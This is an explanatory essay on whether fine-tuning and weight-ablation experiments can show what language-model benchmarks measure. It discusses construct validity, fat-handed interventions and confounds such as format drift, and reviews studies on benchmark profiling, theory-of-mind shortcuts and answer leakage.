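# Side effects of narrow fine-tuning as a confound when testing what AI benchmarks measure

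## Background: how fine-tuning is used to test a benchmark, and how it can mislead

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. It is usually named after a skill, such as mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension, and readers tend to treat the score as a measure of that skill. To test this, a researcher can deliberately change how much of the skill a model has and see whether the score changes accordingly. One way to make that change is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of chosen examples.

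Suppose that a model scores 78% on a benchmark of maths word problems. A researcher fine-tunes it until it is bad at arithmetic, gives it the same problems again, and the score drops to 60%. The drop could mean that the benchmark measures arithmetic, or at least depends heavily on it, but it could also come from side effects of the fine-tuning. The model may now write its answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read, decline questions that it used to attempt, or be worse at following English sentences. Any of these changes would also lower its score on a test of geography.

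### What it means for a benchmark to measure a skill

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They can't measure intelligence or a sad mood directly, so they build tests and then have to argue that the tests track what they care about. They call what a test is meant to measure the construct, and the test's success in measuring it construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. One of its examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one. Of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.

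Evidence about what a benchmark measures often consists of correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the logic with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz (discriminant validity). If MATH scores correlate just as strongly with the quiz scores as with FrontierMath scores, there is little reason to attribute the pattern to mathematical ability rather than general benchmark performance. But larger and better-trained models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a correlation across models may reflect their size and training more than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

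In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed defining validity by causation instead of correlation. On their account, a test is valid if (a) the attribute it is meant to measure exists and (b) differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A benchmark for language models could fail condition (a). If "mathematical reasoning" were just a label for a collection of unrelated tricks, no benchmark could measure it, however carefully its makers chose the questions. Condition (b) excludes tests whose scores only correlate with the attribute.

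Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, takes up the interventionist account from the philosophy of science, on which X is a cause of Y if and only if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. The intervention must change X in such a way that any change in Y is due to X alone. Eronen also explains why a shared cause is a poor substitute for a causal link from X to Y. Suppose that arithmetic skill and a benchmark score both rise with the amount of training data, but the skill has no influence on the score. The two will correlate as long as only the training data varies. If the skill changes for some other reason, the score will stay the same, and anyone using it to infer the skill will be wrong.

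A manipulation test raises or lowers one skill in a model and checks whether the benchmark score moves as predicted. Most validation studies of psychological tests rely on correlations, as Krumm, Huffmeier and Lievens (2017) observe in *Experimental test validation*, but some experimenters manipulate the attribute itself and measure how scores change. This is hard to do with people, since nobody can remove a student's arithmetic skill and compare the result with an untouched copy of the same student. With a language model, researchers can easily alter one copy and compare it with the original. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, ran a test of this kind by setting selected parts of a model to zero instead of fine-tuning it, and found that GSM8K depended only moderately on quantitative reasoning.

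A manipulation test of arithmetic involves training a model to be better or worse at arithmetic. Its scores on benchmarks that draw on arithmetic should rise or fall with the skill, while its scores on benchmarks that don't, such as a history quiz, should not change.

The prediction about related benchmarks follows directly from the causal definition, but the prediction about unrelated ones needs a separate defence. Condition (b) holds for anything that affects the score. The ability to read English greatly affects a model's score on GSM8K, so the definition, taken literally, makes GSM8K a valid test of reading English. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which develops the causal account further, requires the causal relationship to be sufficiently strong. This rules out trivial influences but not reading English, since a model that could not read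 English would get almost nothing right. The history quiz helps distinguish arithmetic from reading English, because a model that lost its English would do badly on both tests. If removing arithmetic lowers the score on the word problems but not on the history quiz, then the word problems depend on arithmetic in a way that questions in general do not.

The unrelated benchmark also serves as a check on the experiment itself. If the history quiz score falls too, the training probably did more than its designer intended. The check is imperfect because researchers have to decide beforehand which benchmarks are unrelated, and they can be wrong. For example, a history quiz that asks how many years separated two wars is partly an arithmetic test.

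### Weights, fine-tuning and forgetting

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training means adjusting the weights. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Narrow fine-tuning continues this training with data from a single task, domain or behaviour. The target skill is the skill that the fine-tuning is meant to add or suppress, and an off-target change is any other change in the model.

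Two methods of fine-tuning are common. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate given answers. For a question x and an answer made up of the word-pieces y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the training adjusts the weights so as to reduce the sum

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of the answer. In the standard version every piece counts, including the ones that have nothing to do with the skill. A model that imitates a thousand terse answers learns to be terse. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each a reward, and the training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

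Neither method specifies what the network should learn from the examples. Suppose a researcher wants to suppress arithmetic and fine-tunes a model on sums with wrong answers. The model could fit those examples by adding badly, or by giving wrong answers to any question with a definite answer, which would also ruin its history score.

Off-target change also arises from the way networks store what they have learned. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with an arithmetic experiment, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. A small network thoroughly learned the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9), then began to learn the 17 corresponding sums that contain a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by 15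 rounds. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

They traced it to the network's use of a single set of weights for all of the sums. This sharing also lets a network generalise to cases it has never seen. French describes a trained network as a point in the space of all possible weights where it gets the old material right. New training moves the network to a point where it gets the new material right, but the new training doesn't include a test of whether the old material still works there. In some parts of the space, even a small change in the weights destroys a great deal of earlier learning.

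Results from a tiny network trained on two addition tables are a poor guide to how much a modern language model would forget. French also reports that catastrophic interference disappeared in networks first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain, and a language model's initial training is far broader than that. Still, larger networks also tend to forget. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another without losing the earlier ones. Researchers try to limit the loss with methods such as replay (mixing earlier or general data into the fine-tuning) and low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to frozen weights).

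Even a very small, carefully targeted change to a model can have side effects. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering the language-specific parts of a model, warns that a model's internal representations overlap and spread across many units, so an edit to only a few features may still affect several functions. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects directly in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to a model before and after a change, had a second language model propose ways in which the two sets of answers differed, and tested each proposal on answers that had not been used to generate it. One of the changes was knowledge editing, which alters what a model has stored about particular facts. On a set of prompts about personality and attitudes, an average of 41 out of 135 proposed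 differences passed the test. Most such differences might never affect a benchmark score, but they suggest that a change with a narrow aim can have broader effects.

### Confounds and fat-handed interventions

A confound is a factor that changes along with the supposed cause and could explain the effect on its own. The opening example has at least two possible confounds. One is format drift, in which the form of a model's answers changes so that a scorer marks correct answers as wrong. Another is a refusal shift, in which the model declines to answer more or less often, regardless of what it knows.

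Philosophers of causation call an intervention fat-handed when it changes several variables at once, so that nobody can attribute its effect to any one of them. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines distinguishes two forms. In the first, applied to fine-tuning, the training affects the arithmetic skill and also directly affects the benchmark score. This rules out any inference from the skill to the score. In the second, the training affects the skill and also some other variable, which in turn affects the score. A researcher who has measured that variable can still check whether skill and score are correlated among cases where it has the same value. Format drift and refusals both belong to the second form and can be handled this way if somebody has measured them. When the other variable hasn't been recorded, the second form is in practice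 as bad as the first.

Fine-tuning also falls short of what Scheines calls an ideal intervention, one that completely determines the variable it acts on. It pushes a skill up or down without fixing it at a chosen level. This turns out to be the smaller problem. If the relationships are linear, and the training changes the skill by an amount α while each unit of skill is worth β points of score, then the score changes by αβ. Dividing by α gives back β, the quantity of interest. Now add a side effect that changes the score by γ through some other route. The same division gives

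(αβ + γ) / α = β + γ/α

and the error, γ/α, is worst when the training has done a lot of collateral damage and not much to the target skill.

### A simple model of a benchmark score

The opening example is easier to think about with the score split into parts. As an illustration, write

score = w × f × k

where w is the chance that the model answers at all, f is the chance that an answer is in a form the scorer can read, and k is the chance that a readable answer is correct. Only k has anything to do with arithmetic. The factor f deserves its place, because strict scoring is the norm: Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review relied at least partly on exact matching, and that 21.1% required particular output formats that models can find difficult in their own right.

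Suppose that these are the values before and after the training:

| | w (answers) | f (readable) | k (correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| After | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.597 |
| After, with w and f at their old values | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.757 |

The score falls by 18 points, but it would have fallen by only 2 if w and f had kept their old values. The model is almost as good at these problems as before, and most of the drop comes from answers that the scorer could not read and questions that the model declined. Someone who attributed the whole fall to the 2-point drop in k would conclude that each point of skill raises the score by about 9 points, when in this example it raises it by just under 1.

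Side effects can also raise a score and make a benchmark look more valid than it is. Suppose a model gets 60% of its readable answers right but writes only 70% of its answers readably. With w at 0.98, it scores 0.412. The model is then fine-tuned on neatly formatted maths solutions and learns the layout but no mathematics. If f, the share of readable answers, rises to 0.99, the score rises to 0.582, a gain of 17 points with no gain in skill. A side effect can also hide a real result if better formatting offsets a loss of arithmetic skill and the score stays flat.

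Holding w and f fixed is one form of what Scheines recommends for the less harmful kind of fat hand, but it has a weakness that the arithmetic doesn't show. The scorer can estimate k only from the questions that the model answered readably, and these may be easier on average than before. For example, suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Across all the questions, k is 0.80. If the model starts to decline one in five hard questions and changes in no other way, k among the questions it still answers rises to about 0.82. A shift like that could hide a small real loss of skill.

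The model also does not account for lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, an AI model with no skill would still have a k of about 0.25, so k does not measure skill alone there. Luck matters much less for word problems that ask for a number, because a blind guess is rarely right.

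## The case for: changing a model's skills can show what a benchmark measures

Most evidence about what benchmarks measure comes from large tables of models' scores on different benchmarks. Supporters of manipulation tests argue that no such table, however large, can show whether a skill produces a score, because of the shared influence of size and training described above. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tries to remove this influence with statistical controls for general model strength.

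### What correlations leave open

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows how large this influence can be. The paper fits a standard factor model to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. A factor model looks for a few hidden variables that would account for the correlations between task scores. One factor explains 72% of the tasks' shared variation. The analysis did not use the models' sizes, yet this factor tracks size more closely than any other factor does (R² = 0.474). An earlier study named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but the paper suggests that it is mostly a stand-in for size.

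A little algebra shows why more data would not help. Let S be a model's scale and general quality, A its arithmetic skill and B its benchmark score, and suppose that

A = aS + u
B = βA + bS + v

where u and v are unrelated influences. Validation is about β, the effect of the skill on the score. But a researcher who plots B against A across many models will find a slope of

β + ab · Var(S) / Var(A)

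If a and b are positive, the slope is positive even when β is zero. Adding models to the table makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the error. A complete measure of S could remove the error, but the number of weights captures only part of S. Including size in the paper's model makes the factors more interpretable, and one of them matters mostly for tasks with several steps of reasoning. The paper still calls its approach "purely observational", declines to claim that the factors cause the scores, and recommends interventions on the models as future work.

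Suppose we copy a model and change the copy's arithmetic skill by α. The two models have the same size and initial training, so S cancels out when we compare them and doesn't need to be measured. If nothing else has changed, their scores differ by αβ. This difference is what matters under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity, though *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours a rival account based on predicted correlations.

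A model with fixed weights retains nothing from one test to the next, whereas a person would remember the questions. A researcher can therefore give the original model and an altered copy exactly the same questions. The researcher can also raise the skill in one copy, lower it in another, and repeat the whole experiment with different training data.

Supporters of the method can accept that fine-tuning changes more than one thing. They can reduce the error from a side effect, γ/α, by looking for training that changes the skill more and does less damage, and they can measure the damage on the model they altered. The error in the correlational estimate, by contrast, depends on how AI developers happened to build their models.

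### Benchmark Profiling: removing one ability at a time

Benchmark Profiling, by Kim and colleagues, is the most complete attempt to profile benchmarks by changing a model's skills. They began with ten abilities, loosely based on a psychological theory of human intelligence: analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning, recall of a given passage, long-term knowledge, and understanding of relationships between entities. For each ability, they had an OpenAI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten volunteers labelled a sample of the questions by ability and chose the intended label 92.2% of the time overall, but only 74% of the time for one ability.

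The next step was to find the weights that matter most for each ability. If L is the model's error on the questions for an ability, the importance of a weight θ is

importance = | (∂L/∂θ) × θ |

The derivative is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight's current value roughly estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. To get the derivatives, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the questions, then discarded it.

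They then returned to the original model and set the top 1.024% of its MLP weights to zero. (MLP layers process each word-piece separately, while attention layers carry information between word-pieces.) No fine-tuning followed. Smaller cuts gave no clear signal, and larger ones did more collateral damage. The result for each ability and benchmark is an Ability Impact Score:

impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

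A score of 1 means that the model lost all of its above-chance accuracy, 0 means that it lost none, and a negative score means that its accuracy improved. Chance accuracy is 0.25 for a question with four options and 0 for benchmarks such as GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer.

Kim and colleagues tested ten benchmarks on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. These are some of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LogiQA and Logical Deduction test logic, and HumanEval tests programming.

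| Ability removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | Logical Deduction | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.227 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.047 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.243 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.047 | 0.266 |
| Relationships between entities | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.045 | 0.328 |

Every benchmark drew on several abilities, and its name often didn't indicate which ones. Performance on GSM8K fell most when the researchers removed long-term knowledge. LogiQA depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction. People often group CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open together as tests of knowledge, but CommonsenseQA relied most on inductive reasoning, and NQ-Open on spatial and temporal reasoning. The programming benchmarks had the highest scores overall, and accuracy on one of them,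 MBPP, fell by 9% to 13% whichever ability the researchers removed.

They also conclude that irrelevant abilities can hinder a model, because LogiQA scores rose slightly after some removals. This is hard to accept, because an impact of −0.010 on a four-option test is less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The GSM8K result is worth working through. The original model got 77.3% of the problems right. After the removal of quantitative reasoning it got 74.2%, and after the removal of passage recall it got 73.5%, so the impacts are

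(0.773 − 0.742) / 0.773 = 0.04
(0.773 − 0.735) / 0.773 = 0.05

On these figures, GSM8K, a maths benchmark, depends slightly less on quantitative reasoning than on remembering what a passage said. But the researchers also tried a broader cut, removing the top 1.024% of all weights, including attention weights. Accuracy then fell to 9.0% without quantitative reasoning (an impact of 0.88) and to 10.2% without passage recall (0.87). GSM8K's measured dependence on quantitative reasoning therefore varies from almost none to almost total with the breadth of the cut.

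The models' answers help explain the gap. In one problem, a woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes of every hour, and the model must work out how long she walks in five days. The original model answers 200 minutes. After the narrow cut, the model writes a fluent solution but confuses hours with minutes and gets 12,000. After the broad cut, it produces a long string of multiplications and divisions and never gives an answer. A model in that state would fail nearly any test that required writing, so Kim and colleagues reasonably preferred the narrow cut.

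It is less clear that the removals were narrow enough to isolate one ability. An obvious check would be to delete the same number of MLP weights at random and see how far the scores fall, but the paper does not report one. The ten removals can partly serve as controls for one another, since each deletes the same number of weights. On GSM8K their impacts range from 0.044 to 0.091. If deleting random weights also had an impact of about 0.04, roughly half of the largest effect would be general damage. All ten sets of questions are also multiple-choice, so weights that help a model read and answer such questions could rank highly for every ability.

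The paper's reported numbers are also inconsistent. The accuracies above give impacts of 0.04 and 0.05 for GSM8K, but the paper's full table lists 0.060 and 0.072 for the same two removals. For NQ-Open, the accuracies give 0.24 and 0.33, but the table lists 0.070 and 0.088. These discrepancies are often larger than the differences between abilities, so the exact order of the abilities is not very reliable. The study is better evidence that researchers can profile a benchmark by intervention than that these particular profiles are right.

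### Training a single skill: theory of mind

Few studies fine-tune one skill specifically to validate a benchmark. The closest examples concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. Harder questions nest beliefs inside one another, up to fourth-order questions such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

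*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used training to test whether such benchmarks require a model to reason about mental states. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 3,200 questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the bare answers raised the smallest model's score from 30% to 81% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of stories about people moving objects between containers. On fourth-order questions, which the training data didn't include, its score rose from 24% to 88%, compared with 46% for the much larger GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on scores and made the smaller models write less, with one nearly doubling its Hi-ToM score while its answers became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental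 state.

Short answers are weak evidence for this, because a network can do a lot of computation without writing it down. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They found a simple rule that answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, including 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The rule names the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question (Oliver, in the example above) left the scene, and ignores everyone else's beliefs. The team found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they examined, including all three benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used.

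A model that has learned a shortcut should improve mainly on data similar to its training data. Zhong and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts. Its ExploreToM score rose from 49.5% to 96.4%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 38.5% to 32.5%. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on every combination of three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, OpenToM. The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when prompted to reason step by step, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. A version trained on the easier Hi-ToM questions also scored higher as the questions got harder, from 73% on first-order questions to 94% on fourth-order ones, which would be strange if it really tracked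 nested beliefs.

Suppose that two benchmarks both measure theory of mind and that a course of training improves it. Then both scores should rise. When only one does, either the training didn't teach the skill or at least one of the benchmarks doesn't measure it, unless a side effect has hidden the gain. With a known shortcut in the training data, the likeliest explanation is that the model learned the shortcut. This shows that a model can reach 96% on ExploreToM by some route other than the skill. It doesn't show that the skill has no influence on the scores of models without such training. (A student who steals the answer key will get full marks on an exam that still tests everybody else.)

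The same kind of experiment can also support a benchmark, which makes it a useful test. Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on OpenToM from 46% to 89%, and this time the gains carried over to other datasets.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, however, the models' GSM8K scores fell close to zero after supervised fine-tuning on theory of mind, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. This drop should worry supporters. The models may have lost mathematical ability, or they may have learned to answer without working through the problem, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

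### Giving every model the same preparation

Another group of studies uses fine-tuning to remove a difference between models. An early example is Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. By training on the test task they mean training on material that resembles a benchmark's questions, without necessarily including the questions themselves. They compared 53 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and fitted the equation

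accuracy = λ · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power that went into a model's initial training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above the chance level r, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point or less on both.

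This comparison alone can't establish that practice caused the gap, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. So the researchers randomly split the older models into two groups and gave only one group the practice material. That group gained an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, close to the gap between newer and older models. When both groups then received the practice material, the advantage almost disappeared.

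Practice of this sort could teach a model mathematics or just what a maths question looks like, so we can learn little about the construct from the GSM8K result. For MMLU, the researchers also changed the form of the test. Normally the model sees four options and picks a letter. In cloze evaluation, the model doesn't see the list, and the scorer takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. This change shrank the newer models' lead on MMLU from 7 points to less than 1. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze form, the newer models had no real lead, but they led by more than 11 points when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models seem to have been mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and the standard version of MMLU seems to measure this ability along with knowledge. The models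 are old now, but this remains one of the clearest cases in which an experiment showed that a benchmark was measuring something beyond what its name suggests.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on the training questions of each benchmark before testing it, which took 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then asked how far the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's τ:

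τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered 76% of model pairs the same way before the training and 88% after it, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This helps someone choosing a model to adapt, but it raises some doubt about whether different benchmarks measure different skills. Before the extra training, tests of language understanding agreed more with each other (0.54) than with tests of question answering (0.37), as expected if they measure the same skill. Afterwards the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.76. Only mathematics remained distinct, with its two benchmarks agreeing more with each other (0.84) than with any other category (0.77 at most). A single component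 explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models' scores on that component rose with the computing power used in their initial training.

Equal preparation therefore removes one confound but leaves the common cause described at the start of this section more dominant than before. The benchmarks may still measure different things. If every available model that is better at mathematics is also better at reading, a table of scores can't separate the two skills. A manipulation test tries to create a model that is better at one but not the other. Train-before-test doesn't, because each round of fine-tuning teaches whatever the benchmark rewards rather than targeting a named skill.

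### LeakScale: a design in which side effects cancel

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), the most carefully controlled of these experiments, manipulates a model's access to benchmark answers to measure how much seeing them during training raises its score. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with one missing value and four candidates to fill it. A private list determined which candidate was correct, and the task contained no clues, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess and would get about 25%.

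For each kind of task, Singh divided the tasks into two balanced halves and trained two low-rank adapters for the same model. Singh trained adapter A on the answers to one half, adapter B on the answers to the other, and both on the same general material. Every task then had one adapter trained on its answer and one that wasn't, and the effect of exposure is the average difference between them. Across two models and two programming languages, the effect ranged from 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. It remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when Singh renamed the parts of the data and rebuilt the examples (2.8 to 5.6 points).

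The arrangement deals neatly with side effects. Suppose that exposure is worth e points, and that the training also shifts all of adapter A's scores by s and all of adapter B's by t. The differences are then

tasks that A has seen: e + s − t
tasks that B has seen: e + t − s

The halves are equal in size, so the average is e. The side effects cancel even if one adapter did far more general damage than the other, as long as the damage falls evenly on both halves. They do not cancel in a comparison between a fine-tuned model and the original.

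Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The effects were also measured with each answer appearing 64 times, and are not an estimate of how much ordinary leaks inflate scores. The larger limitation for construct validity is that LeakScale manipulates memorised answers, so it can show how much a score responds to memorisation, but not how much it responds to the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

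Adapting the design to a skill would be difficult. Singh could teach a model the answers to half of the tasks because each answer was an isolated fact that didn't help with the others. If training on half of a benchmark's questions teaches a model arithmetic, the model will use it on the other half too. The nearest equivalent would be to train one copy of the model on arithmetic and another on an unrelated skill, then test both copies on a benchmark for each skill. The side effects would cancel only if they lowered both copies' scores by similar amounts on each benchmark.

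## The case against: fine-tuning changes too much at once

A manipulation test needs a copy of a model that differs from the original in only one skill. Critics doubt that fine-tuning can produce such a copy. Some also doubt that language models have skills in the sense that the causal definition of validity requires.

### Eronen's argument about experiments on the mind

The doubt about fine-tuning has a close parallel in psychology. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argued that psychologists can rarely show that one mental state causes another, even by experiment. The argument leaves alone experiments in which the supposed cause lies outside the mind, such as a drug or the amount of feedback that students get. It concerns questions such as whether negative thoughts cause anxiety, where the experimenter has to change a thought. It has four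 steps:

1. To show that X causes Y, an experimenter must change X in a way that affects Y only through X.
2. Nobody can change a mental state directly. Experimenters use instructions, tasks and other stimuli, which usually change several mental states at once (they are fat-handed) and push the target up or down without fixing its level (they are soft).
3. Nobody can observe a mental state directly either. Experimenters rely on self-reports and behaviour, so they can't reliably tell which states they changed or by how much.
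4. They therefore usually can't tell whether a change in Y came from X.

Much of the argument depends on the measurement problem in step 3. An experimenter who knew the size of every side effect could try to correct for them, as Scheines suggested for the milder kind of fat hand. In the 2018 preprint of the same name, Eronen claimed that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. By 2020, Eronen claimed only that nobody knows how far such interventions support causal conclusions.

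Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, illustrate the argument with research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use. Experimenters might ask people to resist a plate of cookies and then give them a difficult puzzle. If these people do worse on the puzzle than others, supporters of the theory explain the result by depleted self-control. But resisting cookies could also make people angry or less motivated, and either would hurt their performance. Some of the tasks used to deplete self-control may not even affect it. When researchers tested one of the most popular, which involves crossing out letters according to complicated rules, they found no evidence that it did.

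### How far the argument applies to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is more like the cookies than a drug. A researcher can change any of a model's weights, but doesn't know which change would reduce arithmetic skill and leave everything else alone. So the researcher trains the model on examples without choosing the new weights directly, much as a psychologist sets a task and hopes it affects the right mental state.

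Measurement is also indirect. To find out whether fine-tuning reduced a model's arithmetic skill, a researcher has to give it an arithmetic test, and the score may also depend on how the model formats its answers or whether it answers at all.

Eronen added in 2024 that the concepts themselves may be too broad. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. If these are causally distinct, a questionnaire that treats them as one variable doesn't measure any of them properly. Arithmetic in a language model could also be several separate skills. Remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 may have little to do with working out that a word problem calls for multiplication. If fine-tuning damages the memory for times tables but a benchmark mostly tests the choice of operation, the score will hardly change,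 and a researcher who thinks of arithmetic as a single skill will wrongly conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure arithmetic.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. Eronen also pointed out that psychologists can hold other influences fixed only on average, across groups of people, and that a finding about a group may not be true of the individuals in it. Comparing a model with its own copy avoids this difficulty. Researchers can also look inside a model. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, points out that a researcher can record every unit's response to any number of inputs, return to the same units later, and switch off chosen ones. Some interventions on networks are fairly precise. In one of the essay's examples, researchers blinded a game-playing agent to a particular enemy while leaving its other abilities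 intact.

Copying a model ensures that the two copies are identical before one is fine-tuned, just as random assignment in a drug trial makes the groups alike on average before treatment. But it doesn't solve the problem of a "fat-hand" intervention, one that changes several things at once. If the pill contains a second active ingredient, random assignment won't show which of the two helped the patients. Similarly, fine-tuning one copy may change it in a dozen respects.

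The main advantage of models over people is that their side effects are easier to find. A person who has just resisted a plate of cookies can't take two hundred other tests before the effect wears off, but a fine-tuned model can, without tiring or learning from them. The measurement problem is therefore much less severe for models, at least for side effects that somebody thinks to test for.

### Whether a model has skills to change

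Even with a perfectly narrow intervention, a manipulation test of reasoning works only if the model has an attribute of reasoning to manipulate. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben raises this problem in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Borsboom and colleagues require that the attribute a test measures exist. Freiesleben thinks this may be defensible for people, whose reasoning is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms. For a language model, it is unclear what it would mean to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways we would call reasoning in a person.

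Freiesleben considers two ways to retreat from the strong claim. One is to accept that benchmarks don't measure capabilities, and to treat the language of capabilities as a useful way to describe and predict what models do. The other is to define a capability as a pattern of behaviour, but one behaviour generally doesn't cause another. A model's success on theory-of-mind questions may accompany its success on reasoning questions without causing it.

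Freiesleben prefers an account that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of stated relations that link constructs to one another and to things researchers can observe. On this account, "reasoning" gets its meaning from claims about what reasoning is and isn't associated with and which tasks it helps with.

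Freiesleben takes a ready-made network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad capabilities such as reasoning, each a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the capabilities. A benchmark maker would start with this network, build and check a test for each task, combine the tests into a reasoning score, and compare scores across many models. Reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. If these predictions hold, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

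If the nomological network's predictions fail, either the tests or the network must be wrong, and there is no simple rule for deciding which. Some studies, for example, suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, but accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a model than in a person.

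Borsboom and colleagues had already criticised this approach, arguing that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to pick out exactly one construct, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that networks in psychology are poor because it's hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas it's easy to test one model on many more tasks. And if a real causal structure lies behind the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition.

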